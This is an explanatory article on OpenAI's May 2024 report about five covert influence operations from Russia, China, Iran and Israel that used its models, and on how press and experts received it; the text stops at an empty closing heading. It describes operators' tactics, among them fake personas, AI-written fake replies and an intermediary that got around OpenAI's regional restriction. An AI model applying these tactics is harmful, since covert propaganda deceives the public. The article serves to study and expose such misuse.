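# OpenAI's May 2024 report on covert influence operations

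## What did OpenAI publish in May 2024, and how was it received?

On 30 May 2024 OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced that it had banned accounts belonging to five covert influence operations. Two came from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. All five had used OpenAI's models to produce political material, which they posted elsewhere on the internet while hiding their identities or aims. The company published a blog post, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), alongside a 39-page report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024). The report's main finding was that AI had helped the operators write more, and with fewer mistakes, but did not appear to have meaningfully increased their audience.

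People had been speculating about such uses since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. More than a billion people were also due to vote in national elections in 2024. Ben Nimmo, who wrote the report, told journalists at a briefing that OpenAI wanted to start "filling in some of the blanks", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it stopped multiple covert influence operations*.

### Influence operations and threat reports

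OpenAI defined covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by actors who do not reveal their true identity or intentions. The definition depends on concealment, so it covers even an accurate comment about food prices if a paid operator posts it while posing as a pensioner, but not propaganda that a government publishes under its own name. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) still uses the same wording.

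The 39-page document is a threat report, an established format in which a company publicly describes the threat actors (the people, groups or organisations behind hostile activity) it has found on its services and what it did about them. Social media companies had been publishing these for years. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, starts its own list of reports with a September 2017 notice about information operations on Facebook. It was issuing them monthly by 2020 and quarterly from 2022, and now calls them semiannual. A typical entry gives the number of accounts removed, the country they came from, the people they targeted and how many followers they had. It usually also includes an attribution, a judgement of who is behind the operation, with the evidence for it.

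The day before OpenAI's report came out, Meta published its quarterly *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024). It described six newly found networks, from Bangladesh, China, Croatia, Iran, Israel and an unknown place of origin, and gave an update on Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation that is also among OpenAI's five. Some of the networks had used generative AI. The Chinese network had posted images of posters, probably made with AI, for a Sikh protest movement that did not exist, and the Israeli network had left comments, probably written by AI, on the pages of news organisations and politicians. Mike Dvilyanski, Meta's head of threat investigations, said AI might give operators more speed or volume, "But it hasn't really impacted our ability to detect them" (quoted in NDTV's *Meta Identifies Networks Pushing Deceptive Content Likely Generated By AI*).

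Meta traced the Israeli network to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts, banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The Israeli case in OpenAI's 30 May report involved the same firm, which Meta had publicly identified a day earlier.

### What was new about it

Journalists called the OpenAI report a first, though they did not all mean the same thing. The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says* wrongly presented it as the company's first report on the abuse of its models. On 14 February 2024, OpenAI had published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), about five hacking groups (two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia) that it had cut off with help from Microsoft. The groups had used the models to debug scripts,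 translate technical papers and draft text for phishing messages, among other tasks, and OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave them little they could not get from existing tools. OpenAI itself counts its threat reports from that post. It wrote of two years of such reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published in February 2026.

The May report was OpenAI's first on influence operations. According to a New York Times story reproduced by OODA Loop, social media researchers said no major AI company had previously revealed how its own tools were used for this sort of online deception. That seems right, since the February post was about hacking, and Meta had described what other people did on its platforms, whatever software they used. Digital Watch's *Meta discovers ‘likely AI-generated’ content praising Israel* credited Meta with the first disclosure of AI-written text in an influence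 operation, one day ahead of OpenAI.

The report was new mainly because OpenAI could see how the operators had used its models. It had their requests and the models' answers, and could search the open web for matching posts. Meta could see the Israeli network's accounts and comments, but could only assess that the comments were "likely" machine-written. OpenAI lacked Meta's direct view of the accounts and comments, and admitted in the blog post that "we do not always know how content generated by our products is distributed".

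Nimmo, the report's only named author, was well placed to join the two views because he had spent years on the other side before joining OpenAI. He co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. He then became the first director of investigations at Graphika, a company that maps online networks, and later led threat intelligence at Meta. He joined OpenAI in February 2024, according to a Washington Post profile that ran in the Sun Journal, so the report covers roughly his first months in the job. It closely resembles Meta's reports, probably because of his career. He also credits earlier work by other researchers, including all three of his former employers.

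### Inside the report

Before describing any campaign, the report sets out the rules that the operators broke. OpenAI's usage policies forbade using its services to deceive people, including about who or what had produced a text. OpenAI's first example was content under the name of an author or organisation that does not exist, or that impersonates a real one without consent or legal right. Its second was an automated system that passes itself off as a person, or that fails to disclose that it is an AI where this is not obvious. Neither example mentions politics or depends on whether the content is true.

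OpenAI says that when it finds such activity, it bans the accounts and shares indicators with other companies in the industry. These are technical traces, such as web domains, that let others recognise the same operation. The investigators also pass what they learn to the Safety Systems team and into the Preparedness Framework, the company's process for tracking severe risks from its models. OpenAI promised more reports "periodically" and conceded that it would not stop every case.

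About seven of the report's 39 pages cover trends, which Nimmo summed up as "evolution, not revolution". All five operations used AI to generate text, and occasionally images, which they mixed with human writing and memes copied from around the internet. Some wrote replies to their own posts to look popular. Many used the models for routine tasks, even changing double quotation marks to single ones. Nimmo listed four things that helped defenders, namely the models' refusals of some requests, the operators' own mistakes, the sharing of research between companies, and OpenAI's in-house AI tools. According to the blog post, these tools cut investigations from weeks or months to days. This is OpenAI's claim about its own product, and the report includes no measurements that readers could use to check it.

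The rest of the report consists of five case studies, each covering who was behind the operation, how it behaved, what it posted and how much impact it had.

| Campaign | Whom OpenAI linked it to | What it pushed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Individuals from Russia | Comments on Telegram, often against American support for Ukraine |
| Doppelganger | People acting for the Russian operation of that name | Articles and posts against Ukraine, aimed at Europe and North America |
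| Spamouflage | A Chinese operation that Meta and the FBI had tied to the police | Praise for China and attacks on its critics |
| International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) | People associated with the Iranian entity of that name | Web articles for Iran and against Israel and the United States |
| Zero Zeno | STOIC, the Israeli firm | Comments and articles, mostly on the Gaza conflict and related themes |

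OpenAI's attributions vary in certainty and in outside support. It was most definite about STOIC, a private company. For Spamouflage, it relied on Meta and the FBI for the link to the Chinese state. Bad Grammar was the only one of the five campaigns that nobody had reported before, and OpenAI wrote that it had "linked this activity to individuals from Russia" without giving its grounds. Readers have only OpenAI's word for that attribution, whereas the other four have support from years of outside research or, in STOIC's case, at least from Meta's separate investigation.

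The report gave outside researchers some material to work with. It includes screenshots of posts throughout, and its tables of indicators list seven web domains: four for Zero Zeno, two for IUVM and one for Spamouflage. Three Doppelganger websites appear in the main text. OpenAI shared the more detailed indicators only with other companies.

OpenAI's central finding was that the campaigns "do not appear to have meaningfully increased their audience engagement or reach" through their use of its services. Read literally, this covers only the difference AI made, so it could be true of an operation that already had a large following. The report largely rules out that possibility by also rating none of the five operations above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures an operation's spread from 1 to 6.

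### Press coverage

Most outlets repeated the finding that the operations had limited reach and focused on the countries involved. Some stated the attributions more firmly than OpenAI had. The Record wrote of threat actors linked to the governments of Russia, China and Iran, and the Times of campaigns run by "state actors and private companies". US officials had backed such attributions for Doppelganger and Spamouflage, but OpenAI's report does not tie Bad Grammar to any government. Engadget dated the shutdowns to "between 2023 and 2024". Spamouflage had been using the models in 2023, but OpenAI said it had disrupted all five operations within the three months before publication.

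Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*, by Shannon Bond of the American radio network NPR, gave the fullest account of why the campaigns failed. Nimmo told her that the operators had new technology but still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it", because a text needs a credible channel to reach readers and AI does not supply one. Bond also noted that the campaigns drew little genuine response, some of it from users calling them fakes. Nimmo warned against complacency, saying that operations that fail for years can suddenly break out if nobody is looking for them.

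Reuters was less reassured. Its article *OpenAI has stopped five attempts to misuse its AI for 'deceptive activity'* (Singh, 2024) reported the operations' limited reach but described the news as the latest to stir safety concerns about generative AI. It also noted that OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee two days earlier, led by board members including its chief executive, Sam Altman, as it began training its next model.

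Only Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* pressed OpenAI on what it might have missed. Axios pointed to a Russian fake-news operation, run by an American, that had reportedly used the company's tools but is not among the five in the report. Operators could also use other developers' models, especially open-source ones with fewer guardrails, where OpenAI cannot see their activity. Nimmo replied, "What you have is what we've got so far." This was the most useful exchange in the coverage because it limits the main finding to the campaigns OpenAI had caught.

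The British technology site The Register mocked OpenAI because the operations had little impact, under the headline *OpenAI is very smug after thwarting five ineffective AI covert influence ops*. The criticism is fair, because if the operations were failing anyway, banning them is little evidence that OpenAI's defences are strong.

### India and Washington

The sharpest political reaction came from India, where a general election was two days from its final round of voting. Early in May, STOIC's operation had begun posting English-language comments that criticised the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and praised the opposition Congress party. OpenAI reported that it had disrupted this activity within 24 hours. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a BJP politician and the minister of state for electronics and information technology, called the affair a "very dangerous threat" to democracy, according to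 Firstpost's *'Very dangerous threat'*. The News Minute's *Israeli company attempted to influence voters by targeting BJP* reported that he asked for an investigation and complained that OpenAI had waited to publish until the voting was nearly over.

The complaint about timing has some merit. Business Standard pointed out that OpenAI gave no exact date for the detection. But if the operation began targeting India in early May and lost its accounts within a day, OpenAI did not tell the public for most of the month, while Indians were voting. Chandrasekhar's other charge has much less support. He said it was "absolutely clear and obvious" that the BJP was the target of operations by, or on behalf of, Indian political parties. The report names no client for the Indian comments, and Meta's account of the same firm does not mention India. Nimmo had told the Times that OpenAI found it hard to tell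 whether the campaigns were aimed at particular elections or just trying to rile people up.

STOIC, which could have said who was paying, had not commented on Meta's allegations when Digital Watch covered them. The story soon faded in India, where the think tank VIF later recalled that parts of the media had discussed it "for a couple of days".

In June, Nimmo went to Washington to brief national security and intelligence officials who were preparing for the presidential election. According to the Sun Journal profile, he was taken aback to find that they had printed out his report, highlighted the key findings and marked them with tabs.

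## How did the five campaigns use OpenAI's models?

The operators of each campaign gave the models a different mix of writing and routine work.

| Campaign | Tasks for the models | Where the output appeared | Visible slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Debugging code for a Telegram bot; short comments in Russian and English | Telegram | Posted refusals as comments |
| Doppelganger | Comments in five languages; translating and correcting articles; turning articles into Facebook posts | X, 9GAG, Facebook, its own websites | Put a caption about Ukraine on a video about Gaza |
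| Spamouflage | Comments and articles; summaries of critics' posts; debugging code for websites | X, Medium, Blogspot and other blogs | None reported in its AI-written text |
| IUVM | Articles, headlines and website tags | Its own website | Left a model's message in the tags |
| Zero Zeno | Invented personas; comments and replies; web articles | Instagram, Facebook, X, four websites | Gave several accounts the same face |

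OpenAI used such slips to show that the operators still made human mistakes. It did not say that any of the slips had led its investigators to the accounts.

### Bad Grammar

Bad Grammar operated on Telegram, a messaging app whose public channels let readers comment on posts. OpenAI identified its operators only as individuals from Russia. They first used the models to debug code that apparently automated posting. They then used the models to write comments in Russian and English on particular posts, and published the comments from at least a dozen accounts.

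The operators invented Americans of various backgrounds and from both sides of politics, and asked the models to write English comments in their voices. For Russian comments, they mostly gave the models only a theme. Sometimes two personas disagreed with each other under the same post. Earlier Russian operations had also posed as both sides, and OpenAI suggested the aim might be to attract particular audiences or promote division. Even so, the typical English comment used immigration, economic hardship or the day's news to argue that the United States should stop supporting Ukraine.

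The network concentrated on very few channels. In a sample from February 2024, it tried to write replies for three of them twice as often as for the next ten combined. It targeted Slavyangrad most often, a pro-Russian channel whose readers probably needed little persuading. Another of the three, SGTNewsNetwork, claimed to be a conservative American veteran, but Meta had reported in November 2023 that it came from Iran. The Russians, who were also posing as Americans, were therefore commenting on an Iranian operation's posts.

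The operators followed events. After the authorities detained four Tajik nationals over the terrorist attack in Moscow on 22 March 2024, they started a new group of accounts that called for unity between Tajiks and Russians and for respect for Russian law. They checked their work less closely, and some of the comments they posted contained refusal messages from the model, which showed any reader that a machine was writing for the account.

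### Doppelganger

Doppelganger was better organised. It had been running since 2022 and was known for websites that imitated real news outlets. According to Franklin and colleagues, Meta traced it in December 2022 to two Russian companies, which the European Union sanctioned in 2023 and the US Treasury in 2024. OpenAI banned four clusters of accounts and took their different ways of working as a sign that separate teams ran them.

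One cluster wrote short comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish for X and 9GAG, a meme-sharing site. On 9GAG, the operators posted them with memes and videos in channels about pets, sport or dating, and three to five other accounts replied with "hahaha" or "lol". On X, most of the accounts posted only once or twice. Their comments usually included a link that seemed unrelated to politics (one address suggested solar panels for sale) but redirected readers to a Doppelganger website. The operators had set these sites to open only in the target country, but they got some of the settings wrong, so certain German, English and Polish articles opened only for visitors in France.

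The same cluster also hid its access to the models by using an intermediary, because OpenAI does not offer its services in Russia. The intermediary was linked to companies in Russia and the Czech Republic and existed to get around this restriction. OpenAI cut off the intermediary's access.

The other clusters mostly used the models for editorial work. One translated articles from Russian into English and French and wrote comments to promote them. Many of these articles then appeared on rrn[.]media. Another wrote and corrected articles in French for franceeteu[.]today. A German-language cluster turned articles from grenzezank[.]com into short posts for a Facebook group and page named after the site.

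This German work is hard to reconcile with Meta's account. A day before OpenAI's report, Franklin and colleagues at Meta wrote that Doppelganger had largely stopped using its invented news brands on Facebook. The posts may predate that change, since OpenAI did not date them, or Meta may have missed them.

A Doppelganger account posted a collage of news footage from Gaza in a 9GAG channel about motor vehicles. The AI-written caption was about Ukraine and the American border, apparently because somebody had mixed up the videos. Doppelganger's operators also asked the models for cartoons of European politicians and critics of Russia, but the models refused.

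### Spamouflage

According to OpenAI, besides using the models for writing, Spamouflage's operators asked them to summarise large numbers of social media posts, mostly in Chinese, and to analyse the sentiment in them. They also asked for summaries of what critics of the Chinese government were posting, and for advice on how to apply for social media developer accounts.

In 2023 they also used the models to debug code for revealscum[.]com, a website that called critics abroad "traitors" and published personal information about them. The models did not write the site's content. In February 2026, OpenAI connected the site to a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. A site like this can hurt the people it names even if few people visit it.

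The operation used the models to write some of its propaganda. Late in 2023 it generated articles in several languages accusing Japan of polluting the Pacific with wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant, which appeared on Medium, Blogspot and a Japanese blogging site. In April 2024 it staged a conversation on X about Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident. One account criticized her and others replied, ten comments in all, with the models generating both the post and the replies. But many of the accounts that posted AI-written text posted more material that people seem to have written, judging by its unidiomatic English.

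OpenAI also found hints in the requests about who the users were. One small batch was for text praising a visit to Uzbekistan by China's Minister of Public Security, a subject Spamouflage was not known to cover. The FBI had already linked some of the operation's earlier activity to the Ministry of Public Security. One user appeared to be completing a test assignment for members of the Chinese Communist Party, and another was researching camera lenses.

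### IUVM

The International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian entity, had the simplest workflow of the five campaigns. Outside researchers had studied it since 2018, and the FBI had seized its earlier web domains in 2020. People associated with it used the models to write and proofread long articles in English and French, and their headlines, for the website iuvmpress[.]co. The articles praised Iran, the Palestinians and the "Axis of Resistance", Iran's name for its alliance of armed groups and governments in the Middle East.

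The operators usually generated an article the day before publishing it. They generated its tags, the keywords that help people find a page, just before publishing it. On one article, the first two tags included a message from the model to its user. The timing suggests software was copying the model's output directly onto the site, although OpenAI said poor proofreading could also explain the mistake.

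### Zero Zeno

STOIC, the Israeli company behind Zero Zeno, used the models to create fake personas and write text for them. Its operators specified attributes such as age, gender and location, and the models generated a persona with a short social media biography. The operators also generated comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and articles for four websites that posed as activist groups. Other fake accounts then replied to the comments, again with text from the models.

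The operation ran several campaigns at once. OpenAI described one set of posts about "radical Islamists" in Canada, another that accused pro-Palestinian protesters at American universities of promoting antisemitism and terrorism, and another that presented Qatar's investments in the United States as a threat to the American way of life. Posts in Hebrew praised the leaders of the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation. The comments on India's election came last, in May 2024, and the operators also seemed to be preparing a campaign in Ghana.

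They moved accounts between these subjects. Over four days in early May, one account on X posted something harmless to establish a personality, then promoted the Canadian campaign, then posted about India. The comments were often unrelated to the posts they answered. For example, a complaint about Qatar "buying up" America appeared under a post about Donald Trump's taste in music.

Besides producing propaganda about the Histadrut, the operators asked the models to research people in Israel who had commented publicly on the federation. The models refused to supply personal information.

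Many accounts had profile pictures made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of AI that produces realistic portraits of people who do not exist. Although anyone can download as many of these faces as they want, the operators gave the same face to several accounts, which sometimes replied to the same post.

### How outsiders traced the network to STOIC

Independent researchers found this network months before OpenAI wrote about it, without needing to recognise AI-written text. The academic Marc Owen Jones reported part of it in early February 2024. On 14 February, DFRLab's *Suspicious accounts on X amplify allegations against UNRWA* (2024) described more than 130 X accounts spreading Israel's accusation that staff of UNRWA, the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees, had taken part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. On one day, more than 80 of the accounts posted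 the same text, over 250 times in total, often in reply to politicians and journalists.

The lab looked closely at 114 of the accounts. All but three were created on 25 or 28 September 2023, and 108 used publicly available stock pictures. Ten shared the name Rachel Cohen. One had a bio describing "a middle-aged African American woman" but a man's name and photograph. These creation dates fall before the war the accounts posted about, so the operators may have bought them ready-made or first set them up for something else.

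While watching these accounts, the researchers noticed some of them promoting a new group, United Citizens for Canada, which claimed to be a non-profit founded by worried Canadians. In its follow-up, *Inauthentic campaign amplifying Islamophobic content targeting Canadians* (2024), the lab counted at least 50 accounts on Facebook, 18 on Instagram and more than 100 on X that boosted the group's warnings about Muslims. Some seemed to have belonged to real people before the network took them over. One profile picture still had the label of This Person Does Not Exist, a website of free GAN portraits, at its edge. The lab saw signs that the Canadian and UNRWA networks were working together, but could not establish a direct connection or say who was responsible.

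Meta's investigators started from the lab's February article, found matching activity on Facebook and Instagram, and confirmed that both networks belonged to one operation. Franklin and colleagues wrote that the operators had routed their traffic through North America to hide its origin and had apparently bought likes and followers from Vietnam. Whenever Meta disabled their accounts, they added more, probably from account farms, which sell fake accounts in bulk. Meta's list of the operation's websites has the same four addresses as OpenAI's. Meta did not publish its evidence linking the operation to STOIC.

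The Israeli watchdog group FakeReporter published some evidence of the link to STOIC a week later. Its *Pro-Israeli Influence Network* (2024) identifies several more websites, four of which shared an internet address with a site connected to the network. A shared address is weak evidence alone, because a hosting company can put unrelated customers on the same one. But the operators had also accidentally exposed their source code, which mentioned a username on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work. The name closely resembled that of a STOIC co-founder. That user's public code included something called "stoico_back", which matches the company's web address, and a basic tool for creating and managing social media accounts. A username does not prove who was using it, but this is the most concrete public evidence for the link, and it agrees with what both companies concluded from their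 own data.

Who paid STOIC is still disputed. The New York Times reported on 5 June 2024 that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs was paying the firm $2 million to influence Democratic members of Congress. The minister, Amichai Chikli, denied this, according to Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* (2024). In a statement carried by the Canadian broadcaster CKOM, the ministry said it had no connection with STOIC.

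### What AI added

The report sorted the operators' use of AI into four trends, some better supported by the cases than others. On content generation, OpenAI distinguished between operators who wanted more text and those who wanted better text. Bad Grammar and Zero Zeno produced short comments in bulk, IUVM worked on longer articles, and Doppelganger and Spamouflage did both. In the accompanying blog post, OpenAI went further and said all five had produced more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone.

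Neither document gives the figures needed to check this, such as how many accounts OpenAI banned or how many texts its models generated. The claim about errors also seems inconsistent with Bad Grammar, which was named partly for its "repeated posting of ungrammatical English". Perhaps people wrote those comments, but OpenAI did not explain the errors.

The evidence that the campaigns mixed old and new methods is stronger, because the mix was visible in their public posts. Doppelganger put AI-written comments next to years-old memes, and Spamouflage accounts switched between AI-written posts and clumsy handmade ones within days. Software that looked only for AI-written text would have missed much of what these accounts published.

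Spamouflage's attack on Cai Xia and Zero Zeno's comments on Gaza are the clear cases of faked engagement, since the models wrote both the posts and the replies. Operators could always write fake replies by hand, as Doppelganger's many "lol" comments show, but a model makes it easy to vary them and avoid the repeated wording that had exposed the UNRWA network.

OpenAI called its last trend productivity and illustrated it with routine tasks like IUVM's tagging. The label understates the significance of some of the work, because summarising dissidents' posts not only saves time but also helps an operator monitor people, and may produce nothing for the public to see.

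### What helped the defenders

Of the defences against these campaigns, OpenAI could most directly take credit for its models' refusals. Its blog post says that safety features in many cases stopped the operators from getting what they wanted, but OpenAI did not say how often the models refused. The report's clearest examples are Doppelganger's requests for cartoons and Zero Zeno's requests for personal information. Both involved real people, whom a model can be trained to protect. Most of the campaigns' requests looked harmless on their own. A comment complaining about immigration breaks no rule until somebody posts it under an invented name, which the model cannot detect. So the models wrote the comments, corrected the articles and debugged the code.

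OpenAI also said its own AI tools had cut some tasks from hours or days to a few minutes. It did not link this to a particular campaign, but some benefit is plausible because the five operations worked in at least ten languages, including Polish, Korean and Hebrew.

The cases provide better support for the value of sharing research. DFRLab's work gave Meta its starting point on STOIC, and OpenAI also drew on it. On Doppelganger, Franklin and colleagues had added more than 600 indicators to a public collection of over 5,000. Exposure did not quickly stop the operators, though. DFRLab described STOIC's network in February and March 2024, but the network's accounts were promoting a new website about American universities in late April and began focusing on India in May.

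## Does the evidence show that the campaigns reached few people?

The posts that OpenAI traced probably reached few people. Whether AI affected the campaigns' reach is harder to judge, because OpenAI did not compare their results with and without it.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI graded the campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo had introduced in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Investigators rarely know what an operation is trying to achieve, so they can seldom tell whether it succeeded. Nimmo proposed that they look instead at how many platforms the material appears on and how many communities it reaches, which they can observe from the start. In an essay, *Assessing the Impact of Influence Operations Through the Breakout Scale* (2022), he defined communities as like-minded people who get news or other content from a common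 source, such as a Facebook group or a local newspaper. He counted traditional media and celebrities' statements as platforms too.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that share only one another's posts |
| 2 | Several platforms without leaving the original community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 sites, usually to no response |
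| 3 | Several communities on several social media platforms | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in four places began to pick up its posts |
| 4 | Uncritical coverage in mainstream media | A 2017 Los Angeles Times article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| 5 | Amplification by celebrities or politicians | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about a Syrian rescue group |
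| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an influence operation had staged |

An operation moves up a category when people outside it, sometimes just one person, spread its material somewhere new. A few weeks before the 2019 British general election, Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, presented trade documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked, which moved the operation directly from Category 2 to Category 5. A rating therefore describes a single moment better than a whole campaign. Nimmo described Spamouflage as mostly Category 2 with occasional jumps to 5, as when Venezuela's foreign minister shared one of its videos with his 1.7 million followers.

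The scale measures potential impact, so a high rating does not mean that anyone changed their mind. "Being seen by an audience is not enough for success," Nimmo wrote in the 2022 essay, though he considered going unseen a sign of failure. The scale also does not measure how many people an operation reached. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category 1 if its posts never spread beyond them, while an operation can reach Category 2 by posting the same material on two sites, even if people ignore it on both.

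Nimmo graded OpenAI's cases on a scale he created, but he published the criteria before ChatGPT existed and before he worked for OpenAI, and anyone who finds the posts can apply them. Outsiders would find it harder to check whether OpenAI found all the posts that mattered.

### The figures behind the ratings

OpenAI put Bad Grammar in Category 1 and the other four campaigns in Category 2 because Bad Grammar posted only on Telegram, while the others used several platforms. The lower category does not mean that Bad Grammar reached fewer people.

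The most detailed figures are for Doppelganger. Its typical post on 9GAG got 5 to 10 upvotes, mainly from the operation's own accounts, and 15 to 200 downvotes. The misplaced Gaza video got 11 upvotes and 93 downvotes. People have to see a post to downvote it, so these posts reached a real audience, which disliked them.

On X, Doppelganger's typical posts had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies. When real readers share a post that often, some usually like it or reply too, so fake accounts probably supplied the shares, as OpenAI concluded. One post got three replies, all calling it a fake. OpenAI's rating covered only the activity connected with its models, and Doppelganger as a whole was larger than that.

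Very few of Bad Grammar's comments got any likes or replies. They were also usually a minority of the comments under a post, so they did not drown out other views. But likes and replies are a poor measure of how many people saw the comments, because Bad Grammar posted in channels that already had an audience, and people can read a comment without reacting to it. The same is true of Zero Zeno's replies to prominent Americans on X. OpenAI gave no view counts for either.

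OpenAI found no Spamouflage blog, article or account with high engagement or many real followers. In some cases the only recorded views came from OpenAI's investigators.

On 23 May 2024, IUVM had only 10 followers on TikTok and, on two Russian social networks, 76 on VKontakte and 274 on Odnoklassniki. However, the AI-written articles appeared on IUVM's website, and OpenAI did not say how many people visited it.

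The only hard number for Zero Zeno comes from a YouTube channel that had one video and no views on 25 April. The operation posted mostly on other platforms, where OpenAI found little if any engagement except from the operation's own fake accounts. OpenAI conceded that its findings might be incomplete because Meta and X had already disabled many of the accounts. When a platform removes an account, outsiders usually can no longer see its posts or the responses to them.

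Real users voted on Doppelganger's posts and mocked them as the work of bots. OpenAI therefore went further than its case studies allow when it wrote, in its section on trends, that none of the networks had attracted authentic engagement. Its wording in the Doppelganger case study, that the campaigns earned no "substantial positive engagement", is more accurate.

### Did AI make a difference?

All these figures measure the campaigns' total reach. OpenAI's main finding was that its models had added little to that reach, and testing this requires some idea of how the same campaigns would have done without the models. OpenAI could have compared engagement before and after an operation adopted AI, or compared AI-written and handmade posts from the same accounts, but it published neither comparison. The second would have worked well for Spamouflage, whose accounts posted both kinds.

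The low totals partly make up for this, because AI cannot have brought a post more readers than the post had. This argument works well for Spamouflage's unread blog posts, but it is weak for IUVM's website because the total there is unknown. It also leaves out indirect help. An operator who saves hours by using a model for translation can spend them on other work, and that benefit will not show up in the engagement on AI-written posts.

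Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared another Russian-linked operation before and after it began using AI. The operation ran DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. They then began using AI to rewrite articles with a political slant, and apparently to score which ones were worth using. One article included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Wack and colleagues took this as evidence of which model the site used, though such notes can be wrong.

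The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. They left out a two-month lull just before the switch because including it would have exaggerated the increase. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. To test quality, the researchers had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones, and readers found the website equally credible.

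Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else changed at the site at the same time. They also did not measure how many people visited it, so their results are compatible with OpenAI's finding. Their results do show that an operation can use AI to produce much more material without a visible loss of quality.

DC Weekly also reached people. It helped spread a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Members of the US Congress and tens of thousands of social media users repeated the story, which puts it in Category 5 by Nimmo's criteria. The BBC had exposed the site in December 2023, and it was probably part of the operation whose absence from the report Axios had raised with OpenAI. AI may not explain much of the site's reach, because the yacht story was one of a dozen or so invented stories that the operators had crafted carefully. The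 rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look real.

### What OpenAI could not see

As Axios pointed out, OpenAI could not see operators who used other developers' models. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) studied 2,646 French articles published between December 2024 and December 2025 on 84 websites belonging to a pro-Russian campaign. On 50 of the sites, they found traces of the instructions that operators had given a model. One article ended with the model's checklist of how it had followed ten editorial rules, including one to write positively about Vladimir Putin.

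To identify the model that wrote the articles, researchers had seven models rewrite them and measured how much each model changed the text, since models tend to alter machine-written text less than human writing. The results supported an earlier attribution to Llama 3, a family of models from Meta that anyone can download, and also pointed to models from the French company Mistral. The campaign shows that a large operation can use AI without leaving any record at OpenAI, though it is more recent than OpenAI's report, so OpenAI did not overlook it in 2024.

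It is unclear whether such gaps make covert campaigns look more or less effective than they are. Careless operators are easier to catch, so the five campaigns OpenAI reported may be less competent than average. But successful operations attract investigators, and four of the five were already known, so they may instead be more successful than average.

For most of the campaigns it found, OpenAI did not report the number of accounts or the time between the operator's first use of the models and its ban. That interval affects how much a campaign's failure shows about AI. Zero Zeno's comments about India lasted less than 24 hours, which was hardly enough time to find an audience, so their failure is weak evidence. Spamouflage was already using the models in 2023 and probably had access for at least two months. Its failure is better evidence, but the longer access reflects worse on OpenAI's detection.

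OpenAI also has a commercial interest in finding that propagandists gain few readers from the models it sells. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding, since OpenAI published only selected posts. Still, Nimmo wrote that the operations could reach higher categories in future, especially if journalists, influencers or politicians unwittingly amplified them, as Corbyn had done for Secondary Infektion. OpenAI has since given some other operations higher ratings, so it is evidently willing to report worse news.

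*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but works less well for those that do not need a wide audience. The paper cites an April 2025 report by Anthropic, the American company behind the chatbot Claude, about a firm that ran fake personas for paying clients. Anthropic called for additional ways to assess operations that build relationships and settle into communities. In OpenAI's report, the same objection applies best to Spamouflage's summaries of dissidents' posts, since engagement figures could not measure the harm they might do.

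### How outside experts judged the report

The fullest outside assessment came from Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who study influence operations. In their 2024 essay for MIT Technology Review, *Propagandists are using AI too*, they accepted that these campaigns had flopped, writing that "Audiences didn't bite." They praised OpenAI for putting its assessment of impact "front and center". They thought exaggerating the impact could itself do damage, by convincing voters that trolls were behind every post or that a feeble foreign campaign had cost a candidate the election.

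Goldstein and DiResta also warned against playing down the threat, because operators can keep building an audience if nobody stops them. They cited the Bangladeshi network in Meta's May report. The network was apparently connected to a political party and had gathered 3.4 million followers across 98 pages.

They mainly asked for data. Twitter had once released the posts of state-linked accounts to researchers and the public, and Meta kept an archive of material from removed networks for researchers. OpenAI offered only summaries and selected examples, and the two wrote that powerful platforms "shouldn't just be taken at their word". They were right to ask, because an archive of posts with engagement figures would let others repeat the ratings and would preserve evidence that account removals now destroy.

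Goldstein was even more cautious when he spoke to the news site GZERO Media. In *Generative influence*, Nover reports him saying that people should not "over-index" on the report, since nobody knew which operations were still undiscovered. Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council told Nover that it was good for OpenAI to crack down, but "amusing" for it to express concern publicly about elections while rapidly releasing the technology behind that concern.

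### Experiments on AI-written propaganda

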